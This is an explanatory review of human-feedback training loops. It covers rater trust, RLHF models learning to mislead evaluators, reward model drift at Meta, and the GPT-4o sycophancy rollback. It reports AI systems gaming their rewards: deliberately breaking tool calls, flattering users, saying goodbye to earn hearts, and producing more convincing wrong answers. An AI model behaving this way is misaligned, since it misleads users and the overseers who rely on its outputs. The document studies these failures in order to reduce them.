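Correcting a system can change how much people trust it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), 153 people reviewed three batches of 30 images with boxes meant to mark human faces. The researchers had prepared the boxes by hand but told participants that a system had drawn them. One group only said whether the boxes were right. The other group also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from these corrections. The boxes' accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three batches for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

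Honeycutt and colleagues found that people who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate, regardless of how its accuracy changed. The effects were small, with corrections accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust and 3.5% of the variation in accuracy estimates. The researchers suggest that this happens because fixing an error takes effort and makes the error more memorable.

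In that study, the people who made corrections also believed that the system was learning from them, so the effects of correcting and believing could not be separated. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated them in the first of three new experiments, which used the same face-detection task with 107 people and kept accuracy at 80% throughout. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference. People who made corrections were more likely to think that the system had got worse. They also estimated its accuracy as lower, but this difference narrowly missed significance, and their trust did not differ significantly from other participants'. In every group, estimates of accuracy fell between the first batch and the third.

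The paper's abstract nevertheless states that correcting objective errors lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. The 2020 results support that claim better than the new ones. The two sets of results overlap because two of the four groups in the new experiment consist of participants from the 2020 study.

The other two experiments used feedback that was partly a matter of opinion. A system labelled textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that most influenced each label. One group gave the system no feedback, another corrected its labels and rated its words, and a third also chose five better words. Each participant saw three batches of 15 passages, and the system was right 80% of the time. The second experiment had 144 online workers, and the third had 94 university students and varied the order of the batches. In both, giving feedback had no significant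 effect on participants' trust in the system or their estimates of its accuracy. People in all groups thought the system had become more accurate by the end, although it hadn't changed.

Honeycutt and colleagues conclude that correcting plain mistakes draws attention to a system's faults, while giving opinions feels more like shaping its behaviour. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways, such as that only the text system gave reasons for its labels. The experiments could also have missed a real effect. If feedback changed trust as much as it did in 2020, an experiment with 94 people in three groups would miss it about half the time.

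If the explanation is right, raters who check facts all day may come to trust a model too little, while raters who judge tone may not. But all these experiments measured how people felt about the system after giving feedback, not whether lower trust made the feedback better or worse.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Raters can also believe a model too readily. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder to spot. They trained 7-billion-parameter models either to answer a question about a long passage and argue for the answer, or to write a short program. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded code for passing the two simplest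 tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. None of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but the raters approved of their outputs more often and made more mistakes:

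| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The raters worked as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on questions for both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540 for the original model's). The trained model's answers contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. Its faulty programs were harder to read. In the cases the researchers examined, these programs passed every test the raters wrote, while the original model's faulty programs typically failed the first one.

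Errors like these would carry over into the next round of labels. Suppose half of a policy's answers are wrong, and raters accept 80% of the right ones. If the share of wrong answers they accept rises from 41% to 65%, the share of approved answers that are wrong rises from 34% to 45%. Wen and colleagues did not train a second round on their raters' judgments, so they did not observe this effect.

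Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later inspected the training code and argued in an ICLR blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that bugs may explain much of the result. They report that the reward models for the question task were never given the passage, so they could reward only how an argument sounded. The policy was given such a short extract that about 86 to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from it. The code also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems. Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters often have limited information too.

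Chandna and colleagues reran the question task with the general reward model. They gave the reward model and the policy model the full passage, and switched to a newer policy model that could read it. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying near 50%. When they withheld the passage, as in the original setup, but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other settings or the tests with human raters.

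The original study shows how people responded to answers from models that were rewarded for sounding correct and had little chance of learning to be correct. It therefore doesn't show that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. Developers could create similar conditions without a bug if they trained models on tasks that neither the reward model nor the raters can check. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in products trained on users' reactions.

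Blind judging also limits what the study can show about trust. The raters didn't know which answers came from the trained model, so they could not have relied on its reputation and were persuaded by the individual answers.

### How AI advice changes labels

Studies in which raters see a model's suggestions provide clearer evidence that reliance on AI changes labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to tag quotations from community discussions with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some worked alone, while others saw tags suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1.

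People who saw suggestions often adopted them, which shifted the distribution of tags towards the model's choices. They reported more confidence but did not finish faster. On the main dataset, they averaged 66 to 91 seconds per quotation, compared with 54 for people working alone, though an extra question about the suggestions may explain some of the difference. Time spent on a task is therefore a poor sign of independent judgment.

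The researchers then graded the language models against the tags. The models scored significantly higher when the people tagging had seen suggestions. Developers who test a new policy with labels made using AI suggestions could mistake the raters' reliance on AI for an improvement in the policy.

How much raters rely on an AI assistant depends partly on how it presents its advice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested ten forms of help for people checking whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. People relied on the assistant too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the assistant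 was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

These experiments varied what people saw and measured what they then wrote down, without varying how much people trusted the model beforehand. People who distrusted it might have ignored the same suggestions.

### Modelling what raters believe

If raters have false beliefs about what a model did, developers could estimate those beliefs and correct for them. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when this is possible. They assume that people judge behaviour by its features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball, and that each feature has a reward:

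true value = sum over features of (actual strength × reward)

rating = sum over features of (strength the rater believes × reward)

In the robot-hand example from the beginning of this reference, the hand moved between the camera and the object, and raters thought it had grasped the object. Suppose a rater believes in the grasp with strength 0.8 and gives 8 points. Ordinary training credits those 8 points to blocking the camera. With a model of the rater's beliefs, the system can work out that a real grasp is worth 8 / 0.8 = 10 points. The hand hadn't grasped the object, so blocking the camera earns 10 × 0 = 0 points.

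Even an exactly correct model of raters' beliefs can leave some ambiguity about what they value. Suppose raters believe that all answers with web links are accurate and all others are inaccurate, and they give 10 points to answers with links and 0 to the rest. These ratings show that accuracy and links are worth 10 points together, but not how much each is worth, and more ratings of the same kind would not help. A false answer with links would be worth nothing if accuracy accounts for all 10 points, but as much as a true answer with links if the links account for all 10.

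One rating of an answer that the rater believes is accurate but has no links would resolve the ambiguity. If that answer also gets 10 points, links are worth nothing. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when raters' beliefs together cover all the combinations of features that can occur. The ambiguity would be harmless if accuracy and links really did always occur together, because then no answer's value would depend on how the points were divided between them.

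The calculation requires information about which features the rater cares about, how strongly the rater believes each one is present, and how strongly each is actually present. For a chatbot, often nobody has established whether an answer is accurate. Lang and Forré relax the first two requirements by showing that a belief model can work without matching the rater's features exactly, provided that it can represent every set of values and ratings that the rater's true beliefs allow. They suggest building a belief model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but the proposal is preliminary and includes no experiments.

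If raters' trust changes during training, developers would need to keep re-estimating the raters' beliefs. Suppose raters become more trusting, and their belief in the grasp rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If the system still assumes 0.5, it will infer from their 8 points that a grasp is worth 16 points instead of 10.

### A simulated loop of trust and repetition

A simulation from October 2026 shows how trust could make a model's errors grow. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models a yes-or-no question and a set of reports, some of which merely repeated earlier ones. In each of three cycles, the model's own estimate became a new report, and simulated people passed on one to three copies of existing information. If p is the model's probability of "yes", the rules were

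confidence = |2p − 1|

new trust = 0.6 × old trust + 0.4 × confidence

copies = 1 + (3 × new trust × confidence, rounded down), up to a maximum of 3

Suppose the model is 95% sure, so its confidence is 0.9. If a person's trust starts at 0.8, it rises to 0.84 and they pass on three copies. If a second person's trust starts at 0.2, it rises to 0.48 and they pass on two. If the model's confidence stays at 0.9, the second person's trust rises to 0.65 and then to 0.75, and by the third cycle they also pass on three copies, even though no new evidence has arrived.

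The copies matter because language models tend to treat repetition as confirmation. In a related test, eight successive repetitions shifted ordinarily trained models' log-odds by about 1 on average, enough to turn a 50% estimate into 73%. Huang and colleagues then trained models to track where each report came from and ignore copies. In the feedback loop, this training reduced three measures of error by 65 to 91% on average, compared with ordinary training.

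The researchers chose the trust rule rather than measuring it, and they state that studies with people are needed. Under their rule, trust moves towards the model's confidence regardless of its accuracy, so a confidently wrong model gains as much trust as a confidently right one. In Honeycutt and colleagues' face-detection task, by contrast, participants gave lower estimates of accuracy as they saw more errors. The simulated copies also entered the model's prompt rather than its training data, so the experiment did not update a reward model or a policy.

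### From trust to the next reward

Separate experiments have found that correcting a model's errors can lower people's trust in it, and that AI advice changes the labels people give. But none of these experiments both changed people's trust in a model and trained the next policy on the labels they then gave. So the claim that trust distorts the next reward is mostly an inference, although a simple calculation shows how it could happen.

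Suppose each pair contains a correct answer and a fluent false one. Raters who check the facts pick the correct answer 95% of the time, and raters who don't check pick it 40% of the time. As trust grows, they check less often:

| Share of pairs checked | Correct answer chosen | Reward advantage of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84% | 1.66 |
| 40% | 62% | 0.49 |
| 20% | 51% | 0.04 |
| 10% | 45.5% | −0.18 |

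The last column is the log-odds of the choice, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Once raters check fewer than about 18% of the pairs, the reward model learns to score the false answer higher. Well before that, the correct answer's advantage becomes so small that a modest preference for longer or more confident answers could outweigh it.

Raters who trust the model too little might check its answers more, which would improve the labels. When they compare two answers, their general suspicion applies to both and largely cancels out. It would do more harm when they judge one answer at a time, because they might reject correct answers that they couldn't confirm quickly.

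Sycophancy could connect the two halves of the loop. The raters in the previous section sometimes preferred answers that agreed with them, but a preference in one comparison does not show lasting trust. If agreement also made people trust a model more, they would have less reason to check its next answer.

Developers could test whether raters' trust in a model changes the reward model trained on their feedback. They could show the same pairs of answers to two randomly chosen groups of raters, tell one group that the model is usually reliable and the other that it often makes mistakes, and train a separate reward model on each group's labels. Any consistent difference between the two reward models would come from the difference in trust.

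### Reducing the effects of trust

Blind comparisons are the simplest precaution. Developers hide which model wrote each answer, randomise the order, and mix in answers from older policies. This prevents a model's reputation from affecting the choice, unless raters recognise its style. Persuasive answers can still mislead raters, as they did under blind conditions in Wen and colleagues' study.

Repeating a fixed set of old answer pairs in every round can reveal whether the raters have changed, because the answers stay the same. With 400 independent judgments per round, the share of raters who choose a given answer has to move by about 7 percentage points before the change can be distinguished from chance.

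Check items with known answers can also show the direction of the error. If raters accept more wrong answers than before, they may be trusting the model too much, and if they reject more correct ones, they may be trusting it too little. A single accuracy figure might not reveal either change. Developers would need about 65 wrong answers per round to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise as large as the one from 41% to 65% in the table above, and about 1,500 to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 41% to 46%.

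Check questions must be hard enough to expose misplaced trust. Schroeder and colleagues mixed two check questions into each person's set of 20 quotations. People failed 11.6% of these checks, and those who saw AI suggestions did not differ significantly from those who did not. Yet the suggestions clearly changed their other labels. The researchers picked check questions on which nearly everyone agreed, so the checks measured basic attention.

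Developers can also compare new raters with experienced ones. If the two groups judge the same pairs differently, experience with the model may be the reason. But newcomers may already have opinions formed from other chatbots, and impressions can change quickly. In Honeycutt and colleagues' first 2026 experiment, people's estimates of accuracy fell during a session that averaged 11 minutes. Replacing raters between weekly rounds would not prevent changes within a shift, and it would discard the skills raters had learned and the records developers need to set trust weights.

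Helping raters verify claims addresses the cause more directly, because raters who can check a claim don't have to rely on trust. Jain and colleagues combined AI and human judgments on 1,918 sentences. Their AI checker searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times, and they used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. The system accepted the checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and sent the other 280 sentences to people. On those sentences, the checker was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time.

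Over all the sentences, the checker and people combined were 89.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the checker alone and 80.6% for people alone. Accuracy reached 91.3% when people could see the evidence the checker had found but not its verdict. Raters can also be asked to commit to a judgment before they see any AI advice. Earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues found that this can reduce over-reliance.

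The best form of help can change over time. As Jain and colleagues' raters gained practice, the evidence stopped improving their accuracy, and the forms of help that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate. Developers who offer such help therefore need to keep comparing assisted raters with unassisted ones on answers whose accuracy they have checked independently.

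## Fifteen versions of a chat model in production

Most of the multi-round experiments described so far used simulated raters and stopped after a few rounds. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer loop with real raters and users. The loop produced 15 versions of the Meta model behind AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. Meta made seven of them before the public launch in July 2024 and the other eight between then and March 2025.

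The goal was engagement, meaning that people come back and keep chatting. This differs from users' welfare and from the accuracy of the answers. Someone may send more messages because they enjoy talking to a character, or because it misunderstood them the first time.

### The cycle

Each round begins with conversations that people had with the current version. Filters remove private and unsafe material, and another step discards near-duplicates. The team then adjusts the sample so that at least 10% comes from the first turn of a conversation and no character supplies more than 3%, which keeps a few popular characters from dominating.

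Trained annotators choose the more engaging of two replies. For static comparisons, they read an existing conversation and compare two possible final replies. For interactive comparisons, they chat with a character and compare two replies at every turn. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and sometimes rewrite a bad reply. In separate sessions, they mildly provoke a character to see whether it keeps to its creator's instructions. The team drops pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emojis, because the reward model could learn those differences as a shortcut.

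Two reward models, both built on Meta's open 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1, learn from the comparisons. The pointwise model scores one reply at a time and guides training. The pairwise model compares two replies and picks one, and the team uses it as a second check when evaluating a new version. Smaller models predict user signals, such as whether a person will continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up.

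To build the next version, the system picks the most suitable model from a pool for each recent prompt. That model writes several replies, and the system keeps the best one if its score is high enough. The team fine-tunes Llama 3.1 70B on these replies and other data, uses DPO for urgent fixes to safety and style, and finishes with reinforcement learning. Meta therefore pools its comparisons and restarts from a base model, the two choices that worked best in Wolf and colleagues' simulated rounds. However, the reference for the KL penalty is a running average of checkpoints from the training run, so it restrains the policy less than a fixed reference would.

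### Measuring engagement

Before the launch, annotators compared each version with the one before it. They preferred the newer version only 50.2 to 52.5% of the time, but the small gains added up, and the win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 38.5% for version 2 to 46.2% for version 7. In every comparison between successive versions, the reward model favored the newer one more often than the annotators did, 53.6 to 57.6% of the time.

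After the launch, Meta could test new versions on users. It typically assigned a random 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current one, and compared the groups after seven days. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which a user took part. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who took part at all. The table shows the change in each, and how often the pointwise reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old one's. Internal prompts come from conversations that annotators, researchers and content specialists had with the model.

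| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model's win rate, user prompts | Reward model's win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
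| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but their figures show that six did, since version 8 lost a little breadth. Only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 improved both by more than chance could easily explain.

Feedback did not produce all of these gains. Version 9 let users ask for images. That feature alone raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as the whole version did. Version 10 began to send images unprompted, which the team calls the main reason for its gain.

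Depth is also hard to interpret because a new version can change who counts as active. Suppose 100 active users send 50 messages each, and a better version attracts ten more people who send 5 each. Average depth falls from 50 to about 46, although nobody is chatting less.

### How the reward model aged

The team retrained its reward model as each batch of comparisons arrived and tested every model on every batch. This table gives the accuracy of the pointwise model on static comparisons, where guessing would score 50%.

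| Trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing within a month. Its accuracy hardly changed after that, and was no lower on the December batch than on the October one. On interactive comparisons, it scored 60.8% on its own batch but only 50.0 to 51.3% on later ones, little or no better than guessing.

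Retraining on the pooled data restored accuracy on static comparisons, and accuracy on old batches never fell by more than about 1 point. The December model did slightly better on the September comparisons than the September model had. But new data improved accuracy on earlier batches only a little, which suggests that each batch contained its own patterns.

Between batches, newer policies wrote the replies, different conversations came in, and the team revised some of its questions to annotators, although it says it kept the guidelines as consistent as it could. People's preferences can also shift. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), models trained on one person's answers from one session predicted the same person's answers in later sessions. For some participants, the errors grew over time in three of four settings.

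Meta's table can't separate these causes. To do that, the team would have had to show annotators some of the September pairs again in December.

### One label or three

Meta also had three annotators judge each pair in a set drawn from user traffic, then trained reward models on three versions of the results. One version kept only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, another kept every label, including contradictory ones, and the last kept one randomly chosen label per pair.

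On test pairs with unanimous labels, the pointwise model was right 66.8% of the time before this training. Its accuracy rose to 70.9% after training on the unanimous labels, 70.6% on all the labels and 71.0% on one random label per pair. The pairwise model gave similar results. A single label per pair was as useful for training as a unanimous label, at a third of the labelling cost or less. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which random labelling errors slow learning without changing its direction. The comparison slightly favours the single labels, though, because the unanimous set excluded every disputed pair and so had fewer examples.

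In testing, however, single labels hid the four-point improvement of the model trained on unanimous labels. When each test pair had one random label, the model scored 59.0%, the same as before training. Noise in the test labels makes real differences look smaller. If 30% of the labels are wrong at random, a four-point gain appears as 1.6 points, which is easy to miss. So it can make sense to buy single labels for training and several labels per item for the much smaller test set.

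Even unanimous raters can share a bias, and these raters were judging how engaging a reply was. Nie and colleagues caution that tasks requiring factual precision may still need stricter agreement among raters.

### Recent prompts and inherited habits

Reinforcement learning trains the policy on real conversations that stop just before the model's reply. The team trained the same starting checkpoint on conversations with either the latest version of the model or earlier versions. In a randomised test on real users, the policy trained on recent conversations had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the one trained on older conversations, a large effect for a change that needed no new labels. Recent conversations contain the kind of replies that the new policy will have to follow.

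The training prompts also contain the latest version's faults, which the policy tends to copy. The team showed this by removing all emojis from the reward model's input, so that it could not reward them. The policy still went from an average of 0.2 emojis per reply to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because it imitated the earlier turns. A fault can therefore grow from round to round even when the reward model neither rewards nor penalizes it. Meta now removes repeated phrases and broken formatting from its training prompts, and reports 60% fewer repetitive phrases in live traffic.

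Choosing the hardest prompts caused another problem. The team first looked for prompts on which the policy's replies had low average scores, but the reward model gave lower scores to all replies in long conversations. Role-play and romantic prompts ended up overrepresented by a factor of four. The team switched to prompts on which scores varied most across replies, because this measure doesn't depend on a prompt's average score.

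### Version 12

In November 2024, the reward model rated version 12's replies better on 70.7% of user prompts, the highest figure in the series, but on only 43.7% of internal prompts. In the live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth did not change.

Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overoptimisation on the kind of user traffic used to train the reward model. The pairwise model, their second check, missed the problem and also preferred version 12 on 66.8% of user prompts. It had learned from the same comparisons as the pointwise model, so it probably shared many of that model's mistakes. An outdated reward model may also have contributed. The October model was right on only 55.7% of the November comparisons, but the team doesn't state which reward model trained version 12.

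Meta then adopted a working limit of 65% on the reward model's win rate for a new version, with around 60% as the ideal. The limit acts as a form of early stopping, because it ends a round before the policy has moved far from replies that raters have judged.

The 65% limit is a rule of thumb from one product, and even there the evidence is mixed. Versions 11 and 14 also exceeded 65% on user prompts, and they were among the most successful in the series. Version 14 reached 68.1%, although the team writes that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit. The gap between the two sets of prompts distinguishes the failed version, version 12, more clearly. Its gap was 27 points, and the next largest, for version 14, was 11. With only one failure, this could also be a coincidence.

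### Why user signals made poor rewards

Users' reactions to replies are plentiful and free, which makes them an attractive alternative to annotators' judgments. In a small study, Nie and colleagues found that predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation mostly agreed with their preference model about which version was better. They still decided against using either prediction as a direct reward in reinforcement learning because of when and where people react.

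People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the model is thanking them or wishing them good night. A reward model trained on these reactions learns to score flattery and farewells highly, a problem OpenAI had also encountered with ChatGPT. People also tend to ignore a useful clarifying question and react only to the final answer. The question gets no credit, so the reward model gives long answers higher scores than questions about what the user meant. It can also credit a reply for the user's good mood when earlier turns created it.

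The share of reactions that are positive also varies by type of conversation. Suppose it is 90% in romantic role-play and 60% in image requests, with equal numbers of reactions in each. A model that recognises only the type of conversation will rank a liked reply above a disliked one 70% of the time, counting ties as half, without learning anything about quality. Video recommendation has a similar problem, because people spend longer watching long videos. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a reward that adjusts watch time for video length.

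Meta still used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but only as extra scores for choosing which replies to fine-tune on. This limits how far training can push the policy toward replies that exploit those scores.

Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Over Clicks*, moved further away from user signals in an Alibaba shopping assistant that suggests follow-up questions. Clicks can favour attractive suggestions that aren't useful. After initial fine-tuning on clicked suggestions, a language model therefore scores each suggestion on whether the assistant can answer it, whether it is factually sound and whether it adds anything new. The reward multiplies the three scores, so a false suggestion can't earn a high reward by being informative. Chat activity rose by 6.8% over an earlier version, and improvement levelled off after three rounds. Users'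 behaviour served mainly to test the system, but the policy can still exploit errors in the language model's scores.

### Training on "love" reactions

Another Meta team did train on a user signal directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI assistant. Only about one reply in 1,000 receives a heart. The team chose this signal because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be active in the second week.

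A model with 8 billion parameters was trained on a million replies to predict hearts. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the assistant correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts those versions had produced in live tests. None of the ten had been trained to earn hearts, so this comparison could not show what would happen with a policy that was.

The team then trained three policies that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety:

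| Weight on hearts | Hearts in live test | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to 1,097 or 1,280. The smaller gain is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because reward scores have no natural zero. A drop of 0.25 points implies that a typical baseline reply would be preferred about 56% of the time, according to the helpfulness model.

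With the stronger setting, the assistant began to end conversations needlessly. It repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. In the training data, replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The team saw no repeated goodbyes at the weaker setting, but replies containing "bye" had already nearly tripled, and the policy answered one greeting by saying how nice the chat had been. Both trained policies also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

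The goodbyes explain little of the rise in hearts. If they still received hearts at twice the usual rate, increasing their share of replies from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from the change in tone, since replies became more cheerful and the largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The heart model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

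A live test exposed the error in version 12, whose reward model had wrongly predicted what users would do. But the heart model correctly predicted that users would give more hearts, so the policy that kept saying goodbye would have scored better in a live test that counted only hearts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness, but they did not test this.

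### Whether the loop corrects itself

Nie and colleagues argue that their process is self-correcting, because faults that appear in one version disappear within the next few. Some of their figures support this. Needless refusals on internal prompts rose from 17% in version 4 to 29% in version 5, then fell back to 17% by version 10, three and a half months later. The team also noticed that characters were answering Hindi speakers in English, and found that the reward model was biased towards English replies. It collected comparisons and examples to correct this, and the share of replies in the right language rose from 62% in version 13 to 86% in version 15.

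The team also tracked scores on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, throughout. These kept falling, from 70% for version 8 to 56% for version 14, though that may not matter much in a product built for conversation. Needless refusals on user prompts fell from 49% in version 9 to 15% in version 14, then rose to 20% in version 15.

The team reports no evidence for some of the corrections it claims. It writes that version 12 overused emojis and that later versions used fewer, but its emoji figures stop at version 12, where 16.7% of replies contained emojis, a smaller share than in version 10. Its figures for violations of a character's instructions stop at version 8, by which point the rate had fallen from 26.6% to 5.8%.

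In the clear cases, people noticed a fault and corrected it by changing the data. The same is true of a much faster loop at the coding tool Cursor, which Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor trains its coding model on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. In live tests, edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.3% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%.

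The model also learned to exploit two loopholes. Training ignored any attempt that contained a broken tool call, so the model learned to break a call when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it hadn't written could not lower its reward. (Meta's thumbs-up models, by contrast, undervalued such questions.) Engineers closed both loopholes by changing the reward calculation. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are hard to hide from real users, so each one becomes a bug report. This is plausible for code, where users can see that the work has not been done.

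Users are less likely to report a fault they enjoy. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude by the risk that its replies could distort a user's beliefs or take over their moral judgments or personal decisions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were lower than average where users had acted on the model's advice and showed signs of regret. The study is observational, so it can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

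Meta published no measure of user welfare, sycophancy or effects beyond a week. It counted a rise in positive sentiment, from 47% of replies in version 1 to 63% in version 8, as an improvement in tone, but more flattery would also have raised that figure. A fault that increases engagement for seven days would pass every live test in the series, and the next round would build on it.

A longer experiment indicates that a week can be too short to show how much a warm model's appeal fades. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted Llama 3.1 70B, the model that Meta started from, to be either warm and eager for a relationship or cool and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions, and the participants talked with them every weekday for four weeks. At first, people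 rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the lead was 4 points. At the measured rate of decline, the lead would still have been more than 9 points at the end of the first week.

Over the same month, people with the warm versions became increasingly sad when conversations ended, and their emotional and social health was no better than that of people with the cool versions. Participants chatted on a schedule, so the trial doesn't show how much they would have chatted by choice. If attachment keeps people coming back after the enjoyment has faded, Meta's measures of breadth and depth would still record a success.

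## Testing an update before and after release

In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT's model GPT-4o did well in OpenAI's tests and pleased the users who tried it early. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail how this happened.

### The GPT-4o update

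The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using people's feedback and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

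Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Suppose the main signal scores agreement with a false belief 1 point below a correction, while users' ratings score it 2 points above. If the ratings make up 10% of the reward, the reward gap between agreement and correction is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −0.7, so training discourages agreement. Now suppose three changes each add 10 percentage points to the ratings' share. Any one of them alone raises the gap only to −0.4, but all three together raise the share to 40% and the gap to +0.2, so training encourages agreement.

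Before the release, tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and a small group of users in a live test seemed to like the model. OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk with each candidate. Some of them said this one felt slightly off, although they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. It had to weigh a few people's impressions against good results in the other tests, and it chose to release the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

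The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The statement attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

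OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality faults as reasons to block a launch, even when other results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests, improve its live tests, let volunteers try some models early, and publish each update's known limitations.

### What OpenAI has reported since

Sycophancy tests have the clearest follow-up. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores on a fixed set of messages similar to those real users send, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052, and the GPT-5 version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early live tests of the main model, sycophancy was less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

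OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and the card's section on sycophancy doesn't state whether a different grader scored the tests. If the same grader was used in training and testing, the policy may have learned to avoid only the kinds of agreement that this grader detects.

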